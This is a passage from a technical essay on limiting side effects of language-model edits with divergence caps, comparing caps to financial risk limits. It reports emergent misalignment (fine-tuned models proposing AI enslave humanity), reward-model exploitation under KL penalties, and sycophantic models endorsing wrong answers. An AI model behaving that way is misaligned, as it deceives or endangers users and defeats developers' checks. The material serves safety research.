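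PRUNE, proposed by Ma and colleagues, also acts on the total. It sums all the updates and shrinks any singular value of the sum that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix. In their experiments, this preserved general abilities better than unrestrained editing. But in longer tests by Liu and colleagues, PRUNE collapsed after about 400 edits, as MEMIT did, so the model's behavior still has to be measured even when changes to its weights are limited.

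If the total damage exceeds the cap, the developer can go back to the original model and apply all the edits in one batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 successive edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, whereas batch editing still worked with 10,000. It also introduces a sequential method that produces the same model as a single batch of all the edits so far. Much of the accumulated damage therefore comes from applying edits one after another rather than from the number of facts changed.

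## What happens when an edit is optimised against its cap

A developer can apply a cap to a finished edit, or let an algorithm search for the strongest edit that stays within the cap. In a search, damage tends to end up wherever the cap doesn't limit it. A quantile cap is the easiest of the three to exploit because it doesn't limit how much damage the worst-affected prompts can take. A tail-average cap leaves much less room for such damage and directs the search towards the prompts that need repair. But it makes the search depend on a few test prompts, so the developer needs fresh ones to check the result.

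Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005) draw the same distinction for investments in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*. They warn that a risk measure may assess an existing portfolio fairly well but "fail miserably" as a tool for choosing one.

### How much damage each cap lets through

Suppose an algorithm optimises an edit on 1,000 test prompts, with each cap set at 0.05 nats and α = 99%.

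| Cap | What it limits | Most damage on one prompt | Prompts that can have 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 nats over all prompts | 50 nats | 12 |
| 99% quantile | 0.05 nats on each of 990 prompts | No limit | 10 |
| 99% tail average | 0.5 nats over the ten worst prompts | 0.5 nats | 0 |

The mean cap allows one prompt to reach 50 nats if the edit leaves all the others alone. At the same threshold, it even lets the algorithm ruin two more prompts than the quantile cap does. But under the mean cap, damage to any prompt reduces the damage allowed on the rest, while the quantile cap puts no limit on damage to the ten worst prompts.

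The caps differ much less in the total number of harmful responses they allow. If the original model practically never gave harmful responses, then by the earlier bound for whole responses, the edited model could give at most 49 per 1,000 prompts under the mean or tail-average cap, and 58 under the quantile cap. The tail-average cap mainly prevents the algorithm from concentrating the harm. Under it, the probability of a harmful response to any single prompt could reach 39%, compared with practically 100% under the other two caps.

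An editing algorithm is optimised to make the edit succeed, and protecting other prompts makes this harder, some more than others. Under a quantile cap, the easiest way to comply is to protect 990 prompts and leave the ten hardest to protect unprotected. For a ROME edit, those ten probably concern other facts about the edited subject, which Takahashi and colleagues found to be damaged most.

### Investors who optimise against a limit

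*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies this behaviour in an investor who must keep final wealth above a floor with a given probability. The investor can insure against each state of the market separately. The best strategy is to insure against moderately bad states but not the worst ones, which are the most expensive to insure against. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less wealth in the worst states than they would have without the requirement.

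In an invented example of this effect, an investor with 100 euros and logarithmic utility must have a 99% chance of ending with at least 80 euros.

| State of the market | Probability | Cost today of 1 euro in this state | Wealth without the limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.78 | 115.4 | 108.5 |
| Bad | 9% | 0.18 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Worst | 1% | 0.04 | 25.0 | 23.5 |

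The limit reduces the loss in the bad state from 50 euros to 20 but increases the loss in the worst state from 75 to 76.5. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead, which makes losses in the worst states smaller than they would be with no limit.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that expected shortfall, which is a tail average, can fail too. The trader in their model doesn't bear extreme losses in full. A trader who bankrupts the bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, but not billions.

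Suppose the trader must keep the 99% expected shortfall at or below 10 million euros. A contract that earns 1 million with a probability of 99.999% and otherwise loses about 11 billion meets this limit exactly. The worst 1% of outcomes consists mostly of the 1 million gain, and the loss is so rare that the average loss over that 1% is only 10 million. If the loss is ten times rarer, it can be about ten times as large. By making the loss ever rarer and larger, the trader can get arbitrarily close to the best result that would be possible if there were no limit. The same method works against a limit on the mean loss, which is the expected shortfall when the tail covers all outcomes.

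The proof requires three main assumptions:

- The trader's dissatisfaction grows more slowly than the loss. Limited liability is the extreme case, in which it stops growing.
- The trader can buy or sell a payoff in any state of the market, and losses have no upper limit.
- For the worst states, the price of insurance relative to their probability rises without limit. The trader can then earn enough by selling this insurance to finance any gain. The standard Black–Scholes model of share prices satisfies this condition unless the share's expected return equals the risk-free interest rate.

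Armstrong and Brigo find that a limit based on a conventional risk-averse utility function does restrain such a trader in reasonable markets, because under that function doubling a loss makes it more than twice as bad. The result also applies only to a limit the trader must meet once. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) stresses that the situation is very different if the limit applies throughout trading.

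### Which assumptions hold for an edit

An algorithm that maximises an edit's success within a cap resembles a trader with limited liability, because damage that the cap doesn't count has no effect on its objective, however large. The algorithm is more constrained than the trader, though. All prompts pass through the same weights, so it can't choose the damage on each one separately. Protecting one fact about the Louvre may protect others as well.

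Basak and Shapiro's mechanism is the more likely of the two to carry over to model edits. It mainly requires that some prompts are harder to protect than others, and that effort spent on the easy ones leaves less for the rest. A quantile cap could then make the worst damage greater than it would be with no cap, but this isn't inevitable, because a change to the edit might reduce damage on every prompt, including the worst affected.

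Armstrong and Brigo's result depends on losses being unlimited, and KL divergence has no upper limit. Over all possible prompts, a cap of 0.05 nats on the 99% tail average allows 500 nats of damage on one prompt in a million. One remedy is again to use a bounded measure. With a cap of 0.05 on the tail average of total variation distance, the model's behaviour can change completely on at most one prompt in 2,000, and there is no gain from making the damage more extreme.

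Another remedy is to cap the average squared damage, which is close to what Armstrong and Brigo recommend. Suppose the cap is 0.0025, the value for an edit that does 0.05 nats of damage on every prompt. The damage can then reach 1.6 nats on one prompt in 1,000, or 50 nats on one in a million. This cap is looser than the tail-average cap in the first case but ten times stricter in the second.

Model edits also have no obvious equivalent of the rising insurance price. An equivalent would require an edit to gain more and more success per nat as its damage falls on fewer and fewer prompts, but success can't exceed 100%. On a finite test set, damage also can't be concentrated on fewer than one prompt. The more serious loophole is that none of the three caps limits damage on prompts outside the test set.

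### How each cap steers the search

Many editing algorithms improve an edit in small steps. At each step, they calculate a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would affect the damage. The three measures differ in how they combine the gradients for individual prompts.

The mean gives each of 1,000 prompts a weight of only 0.001, but it still responds to severe damage. For a small edit, reducing the edit's strength by 1% lowers the divergence on every prompt by about 2%, so the prompts with the highest divergence contribute most to the drop in the mean.

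The quantile depends only on the prompt that ranks 990th, so its gradient depends only on that prompt. Reducing the damage on a worse prompt from 4 nats to 3 doesn't change the quantile, so the cap doesn't push the algorithm to do it. Counting the prompts above the limit is no better, because a small change to the edit usually leaves the count the same. The quantile is also not convex, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution. Kondor and colleagues left value-at-risk, the quantile measure used in finance, out of their comparison because it isn't convex.

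The tail average gives each of the ten worst prompts a weight of 0.1 and all others zero. This directs the search to where the damage is greatest, but those ten prompts change as the edit changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which the section on the tail average used to calculate expected shortfall, makes it unnecessary to sort the prompts at every step. It treats the threshold t as one more number to optimise, as Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, explain. The algorithm minimises

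t + average of max(dᵢ − t, 0) / (1 − α)

over the edit and t together, while also rewarding the edit's success.

For example, a training step might use a batch of ten prompts with α set to 80%, so the tail consists of the two worst prompts. The damage is 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 nats on three prompts and 0.01 on each of the other seven, so the tail average is 0.25 nats. The algorithm starts with t = 0.05. Three prompts exceed this threshold, by 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 nats, so the formula gives 0.05 + 0.45 / 2 = 0.275 nats.

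The algorithm first adjusts t. The slope of the formula with respect to t is 1 − (share of prompts above t) / (1 − α), which here is 1 − 0.3 / 0.2 = −0.5. A negative slope means t is too low. With a step size of 0.1, t rises by 0.05 to 0.10, and the formula now gives 0.10 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.25, the exact tail average.

It then adjusts the edit, giving a weight of 0.5 to each of the only two prompts that still exceed t. Suppose this lowers their damage to 0.24 and 0.16 nats but raises the third prompt's from 0.10 to 0.12. The tail average falls to 0.20. The third prompt now exceeds t, so the next step includes it too.

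The formula never gives less than the tail average, whatever the value of t, so an edit that meets the cap with a poorly chosen t also meets it with the best one. For portfolios, whose losses are proportional to the amounts invested, the formula leads to a linear programme, which computers solve quickly and exactly. Language models lack this structure. Liu and colleagues, who train a small network to predict t for each prompt, prove only that their algorithm approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement.

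High values of α also require large batches. At α = 99%, 53% of random batches of 64 prompts contain no prompt from the worst 1%, so those batches give the algorithm no information about how to repair the tail.

### Training language models on their worst outputs

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train language models with a tail-average objective, but to improve the worst responses rather than to limit the side effects of an edit. They adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model. Because the model must first learn what good responses look like, their algorithm starts with all responses in a batch, then gradually drops the better ones until only the lowest-scoring share remains.

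They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxic language. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The scores varied considerably between the three training runs. Perplexity on positive reviews was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after risk-averse training, a small loss of fluency. Risk-averse training also did better on the two toxicity tasks and with the larger GPT-J.

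The average return during training was lower than with ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of high-scoring responses left in each batch, so it doesn't show that the model became worse on average. In their tests on film reviews and comments, the risk-averse model did better across the whole range of prompts. However, stronger risk aversion reduced fluency further. When they narrowed the final share of responses from 40% to 20%, the average reward on film reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6.

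Liu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they measured both a narrow tail and something close to the average. They trained separate versions of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. They also trained one adjustable model for all levels. The table shows average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, and higher is better.

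| Model | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.57 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On film reviews, training on nearly all responses produced a better broad average but left the worst 20% below the original model's level. One would expect this from optimising against an average, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.25, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. On the safety task, training on the worst 10% was better by both measures, so focusing on the tail doesn't always reduce average performance. The gain in the tail was much larger than the variation between runs.

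The adjustable model nearly matched or slightly exceeded the better of the two fixed versions in every column, but only because Liu and colleagues set it to a different level for each measurement. The version using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula also did better in most cases than Chaudhary and colleagues' method of selecting the worst responses.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) write that methods aimed at bad outputs typically reduce average performance, and that tail-average training usually needs many samples. As a model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training has fewer chances to suppress them.

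Their solution is to train a second model to find the first one's bad responses. They tested it by having DistilGPT2, another small model, continue "This man is a" with up to two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped reducing this probability by much, while the new method reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. The new method needs about twice as many samples per training step. A developer could similarly train a model to write prompts for which an edit damages the responses, instead of relying on random prompts to find them.

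### Overfitting to the tested tail

A search can also succeed on the test prompts by chance. Kondor and colleagues studied this with simulated assets that were independent and equally risky, so the best portfolio held the same amount of each. An algorithm given only a limited number of past returns produced a portfolio with very unequal amounts, and its true risk was higher than necessary. The table shows how many observations per asset are needed to keep this excess risk to 10% or 5%. The figures for expected shortfall come from Caccioli and colleagues. Those for variance, which uses all the data, follow from a formula in the 2005 paper.

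| Measure that the algorithm minimises | 10% excess risk | 5% excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 6 | 11 |
| 90% expected shortfall | 17 | 33 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 35 | 72 |

At the 97.5% level that bank regulators use, a portfolio of 100 shares would need 3,500 daily returns, or 14 years of data, to keep the excess to 10%. Real returns have heavier tails than the simulated ones, which makes the problem worse. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, suspect that coherent measures in general may be very sensitive to sampling error.

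With about two observations per asset, the expected shortfall that the algorithm calculates on the data used for the search falls to zero, while the true excess risk grows without limit. Caccioli and colleagues write that this estimate "seems to be the most encouraging where it becomes the most misleading". This happens because one combination of assets may, by chance alone, beat another on every observed day. The algorithm then bets heavily on the first and against the second.

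An edit can't fail in quite this way, because KL divergence is never negative and the algorithm can't find an apparently unlimited gain. But an edit may adjust millions of weights while the test set has only 1,000 prompts, ten of them in the tail. The algorithm may find a change that spares those ten prompts and damages others like them. The portfolio figures don't show how often this happens with edits. Related prompts use the same parts of the model, so protecting one may protect many, whereas the simulated assets had nothing in common.

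Limiting the size of the update might reduce overfitting. In *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall*, Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) object that a restriction strong enough to stabilise a portfolio would determine the result almost regardless of the data. This objection is weaker for edits, because the developer wants the model to stay close to the original, but the restriction could also prevent the edit from working.

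A more reliable safeguard is to test the edit on prompts that the search did not use. Suppose an algorithm tries 1,000 edits, each of which ruins a different random 2% of all prompts. Each edit has only a 0.24% chance of leaving all 299 prompts in a test set untouched, but there is a 91% chance that at least one will. If an edit passes, the developer would wrongly conclude that it spares at least 99% of prompts. On 299 new prompts, the same edit would have only a 0.24% chance of passing.

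The confidence levels for a given sample size therefore apply only to prompts that the algorithm hasn't used. If the edit fails and the developer resumes the search, the next check needs a new set of prompts, because the first set has now influenced the result. Each set should include plenty of prompts close to the edited subject, where the search is most likely to have left damage.

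## Whether a small divergence means little harm

All three caps limit the KL divergence, on the assumption that an edit can do little harm if it barely changes the model's output distribution. A low divergence limits how often new harm occurs, but not how severe it is. An edit can make a catastrophic response a million times as likely on every prompt and still stay within all three caps. Other measures would give such a response more weight, but they are harder to estimate or require a definition of harm. In experiments, penalising divergence greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause, but it sometimes also blocked the intended change.

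### Rare outputs on every prompt

The quantile and the tail average single out the prompts with the most damage, but the damage on each prompt is itself an average over all the responses the model might give. This average weights each response by its probability under the original model, so a response that the original model almost never gave hardly counts.

Suppose edit F raises the probability of a catastrophic response, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, from one in a billion to one in 1,000 on every prompt. All other responses become slightly less likely, in proportion. The divergence is

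KL(P‖Q) = 10⁻⁹ · ln( 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ ) + (1 − 10⁻⁹) · ln( (1 − 10⁻⁹) / (1 − 10⁻³) ) ≈ 0.001 nats

The first term, for the catastrophic response, is almost zero. Nearly all of the 0.001 nats comes from the slight drop in the other responses' probabilities.

Edit G, by contrast, raises the same response to 99.9% on one prompt in 1,000 and leaves the other prompts alone.

| Measure | F | G |
|---|---|---|
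| Catastrophic responses per million | 1,000 | 999 |
| Mean divergence | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 99% quantile | 0.001 | 0 |
| 99% tail average | 0.001 | 0.69 |

The two edits are equally dangerous if users send all prompts equally often. A tail-average cap of 0.05 nats rejects G, but F would pass any of the three caps even at 0.002 nats, because its divergence is the same on every prompt.

The earlier bound still holds, so a divergence of 0.001 nats allows at most about one new harmful response in 1,000, and F reaches that limit. One rude reply in 1,000 may be acceptable. But if the model writes a million responses a day, F increases catastrophic responses from about one every three years to 1,000 a day. To keep catastrophic responses below one in a million, the developer would need a cap of about 0.000001 nats. Shifting an even choice between two synonyms to 50.1% and 49.9% would exceed that cap.

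Some editing methods exclude rare outputs from the divergence calculation. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a KL penalty to existing methods, but calculate it over only the 10 to 50 tokens with the highest original probability. This saves time and avoids constraining unlikely tokens too much. They then rescale the selected tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. If F's catastrophic response began with a token outside this list, and the listed tokens kept their relative probabilities, the penalty at that first position would be zero.

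### Giving rare outputs more weight

One remedy is to measure the divergence from the edited model to the original, which weights each response by its new probability. For F this gives

KL(Q‖P) ≈ 10⁻³ · ln( 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁹ ) − 10⁻³ ≈ 0.013 nats

This is 13 times as high, but F would still pass a cap of 0.02 nats. With a cap of 0.05 nats in this direction, the probability of a one-in-a-billion response could rise to about one in 280. With the same cap in the usual direction, it could rise to one in 20.

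Reversing the direction makes other damage less visible. Suppose the original model includes a safety warning in half of its responses, and an edit reduces this to one in a billion:

| Measure | Edit F | Edit that removes the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original-to-edited KL | 0.001 | 9.7 |
| Edited-to-original KL | 0.013 | 0.69 |
| Largest log-ratio, ln(Q/P) | 13.8 | 0.69 |

A developer who worries about both kinds of damage could cap the divergence in both directions. Estimating the reverse direction requires responses from the edited model, so the developer has to generate new ones for every edit.

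The log-ratio in the last row compares a response's two probabilities without weighting the result. If its maximum is c, no response or set of harmful responses has become more than eᶜ times as likely. With a cap of 0.69, a one-in-a-billion catastrophe could become at most a two-in-a-billion one. Expected harm could also at most double, on any scale of severity that starts at zero.

But no developer can check every possible response, and the changes allowed for single tokens add up. If each token's log-probability can rise by at most 0.01, a 200-token response could still become e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The cap also rejects harmless edits, such as one that raises the probability of a spelling mistake from one in a trillion to one in a billion. As with KL divergence, the calculation should start from the model's raw scores.

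A check that takes less work is to sample responses from the edited model and calculate the log-ratio of each. In 2,995 responses after edit F, the chance of at least one catastrophic response is 95%. The developer could notice such a response by its log-ratio of 13.8, even without ever having thought of weapons. But long responses can also reach high log-ratios through many harmless changes in wording, so someone would have to read the suspicious ones. The developer would need about three million responses to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence.

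The most direct remedy is to weight each response by its severity. If weapon instructions are a million times as bad as a rude reply, each response after edit F does as much expected harm as 1,000 rude replies. But the developer then has to decide what counts as harm and how bad it is, which bounds based on KL divergence don't require. The result also depends heavily on the severity assigned to the worst responses, which is the hardest to estimate. Random sampling rarely produces those responses, so the developer might need a second model trained to find them, like the one Zhao and colleagues used.

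### When severity has a heavy tail

Even in the reverse direction, a small divergence can allow a large rise in expected harm if severity has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given severity falls more slowly than any exponential as that severity rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the corresponding result for rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In RLHF, developers penalise the edited-to-original divergence to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error and utility has a light tail, such a policy can reach that reward without being more useful than the original model.

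The proof constructs a policy that makes the very highest rewards slightly more common. The same construction works with severity in place of reward. Suppose a response from the original model has a severity above x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. The average severity is then 1.5. An edit now raises the probability of exceeding some high threshold t to 1/t:

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Original-to-edited KL | Edited-to-original KL | Average severity after |
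|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.013 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 3.0 |

The average severity doubles in every row, while both divergences approach zero. Responses beyond the threshold t have an average severity of 1.5t, so giving them a probability of 1/t always adds about 1.5 to the overall average. The reverse divergence is roughly ln(t²)/t, which shrinks because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate a stronger version, with a probability of 1/t^0.8. At a threshold of a million, this would raise the average severity to about 25 with a reverse divergence of only 0.0005 nats. Higher thresholds would raise the average without limit.

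Kwa and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits the rise in the average if the tail is light, but only for the reverse (edited-to-original) divergence. If severity exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 to one in 1,000 would produce a reverse divergence of about 1 nat instead of 0.013. The original-to-edited divergence would still be 0.001 nats, since it hardly depends on how rare the response used to be. A cap in this usual direction therefore can't limit expected harm unless severity has an upper limit, even if the tail is light.

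The theorem describes only what a cap permits, so it doesn't show what a typical edit does. RLHF optimizes for high rewards, whereas there is no particular reason to expect an editing algorithm to make catastrophic responses more likely. Even in RLHF, Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds, because the policies in their proof are only some of those that earn high rewards.

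They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, so their tail was light. On random tokens, the small model's scores also looked light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing that a model could exploit while keeping the divergence small. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

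This result is reassuring about those reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. It is weaker evidence about harm, because harm depends on what people do with a text, and a reward model scores only the text itself. Kwa and colleagues point out that many real quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

### Narrow training with broad misbehaviour

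Fine-tuning on a narrow task is a practical test of whether limiting divergence limits harm. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. According to a Japanese-language summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

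In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with about 5,400 examples of each. A language model judged the answers to general questions and to questions on the trained subject. The table shows the share it judged misaligned.

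| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by at least 90% in every case, which supports using divergence as a stand-in for harm. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the original model's misalignment rate was only 0.08%. Kaczér and colleagues also applied the penalty to the training examples, not to unrelated prompts, so it held back the intended change as well. With the penalty, the model couldn't learn an artificial algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings, although it learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better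 than it did without the penalty.

Another method did better by targeting harm more specifically. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary, well-behaved examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. When the model was trained on legal advice, this reduced misalignment on general questions to 0.8% but left it at 21.7% on legal questions, almost the same as without any defence. A KL penalty can't target harm because it penalises harmful and harmless changes alike.

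In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a cap on collateral damage. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while penalising the edited model's divergence from the original on about 300 general examples of good behaviour from outside the training task. This kept the bad advice largely confined to medicine, and it worked better than more sophisticated methods or simply adding the examples to the training data. Every method still involved some trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere.

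The size of these effects may depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few well-behaved examples. The apparent speed was largely due to response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty strength or cap that worked for one dataset will work for the next.

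### Finding changes without a fixed test

Standard tests can also miss harmful changes that occur in ordinary responses. A yes-or-no test of personality and values showed almost nothing wrong with the edited model that had drifted towards Albania. Pope and colleagues found the drift by comparing full responses. They gave a language model 20 pairs of responses to similar prompts, one from each version of the model, and had it describe a difference. A second language model used this description to judge which version had written each of 200 new responses. They accepted the description only if the judgements were clearly better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

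On the personality prompts, an average of 41 out of 135 proposed differences passed. A greater readiness to justify harm or deception and a tendency to endorse dominance recurred across all the prompts. The edits succeeded 98% of the time.

This result shows the risk of measuring divergence on a single token. Divergence can be low on "yes" or "no" but large over the explanation that follows, so measuring it over the whole response might have caught the change. The result doesn't show how often the edited model endorsed harm. A description can pass because one part of it helps tell the versions apart, even if another part is wrong. The choice of judge also affects how many differences pass. Averaged over three sets of prompts, 29 passed with one language model as the judge and 14 with another. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical responses and may miss rare failures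 such as edit F's.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, look for side effects inside the model. Their method, MNEME, runs about 200 million tokens of general text or chat through the original and the changed model. It breaks the models' internal activity into roughly 100,000 features and identifies those that became stronger or weaker. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it most.

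After three models had unlearned hazardous knowledge, MNEME identified which academic subjects they had got worse at with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing. It was less accurate for emergent misalignment, at 68% according to the results table, though the paper's introduction gives 50%. In a test with harmless instruction data, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than MNEME by guessing the side effects (94% against 93%). MNEME can help identify where to test an edit, but a change in a feature doesn't prove that behaviour has changed, or that the change is harmful.

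Liu, Chen and colleagues add random noise to the numbers that represent an edited prompt inside the model, instead of writing more prompts. They then compare the model's internal state before and after the edit. On Llama 3, after 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored 77 on CounterFact's locality test and MEMIT scored 70, but the two were almost tied on the noisy inputs, with similarity scores of 83.3 and 83.7. Many of these inputs correspond to no real text, so it is unclear how much the tie matters to users.

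### Prompts that nobody tested

If the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt, the three caps, the reverse divergence and the log-ratio all miss damage on those prompts. Methods that work without a fixed test also miss it, unless their own inputs represent that kind of prompt.

A penalty during training has the same limitation. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. The answers that users proposed in the training data were always correct, so the model learned to agree. It then also confirmed wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. Training examples that corrected users about capital cities didn't prevent this on questions about divisors, and only examples about divisors did. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that narrow examples may prevent the problem mainly in related subjects.

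A similar fault reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release evaluations didn't specifically measure flattery. The update was much broader than a model edit, and OpenAI intended it to change how the model responded. A high divergence would have shown only that the responses had changed, not that they had become harmful.
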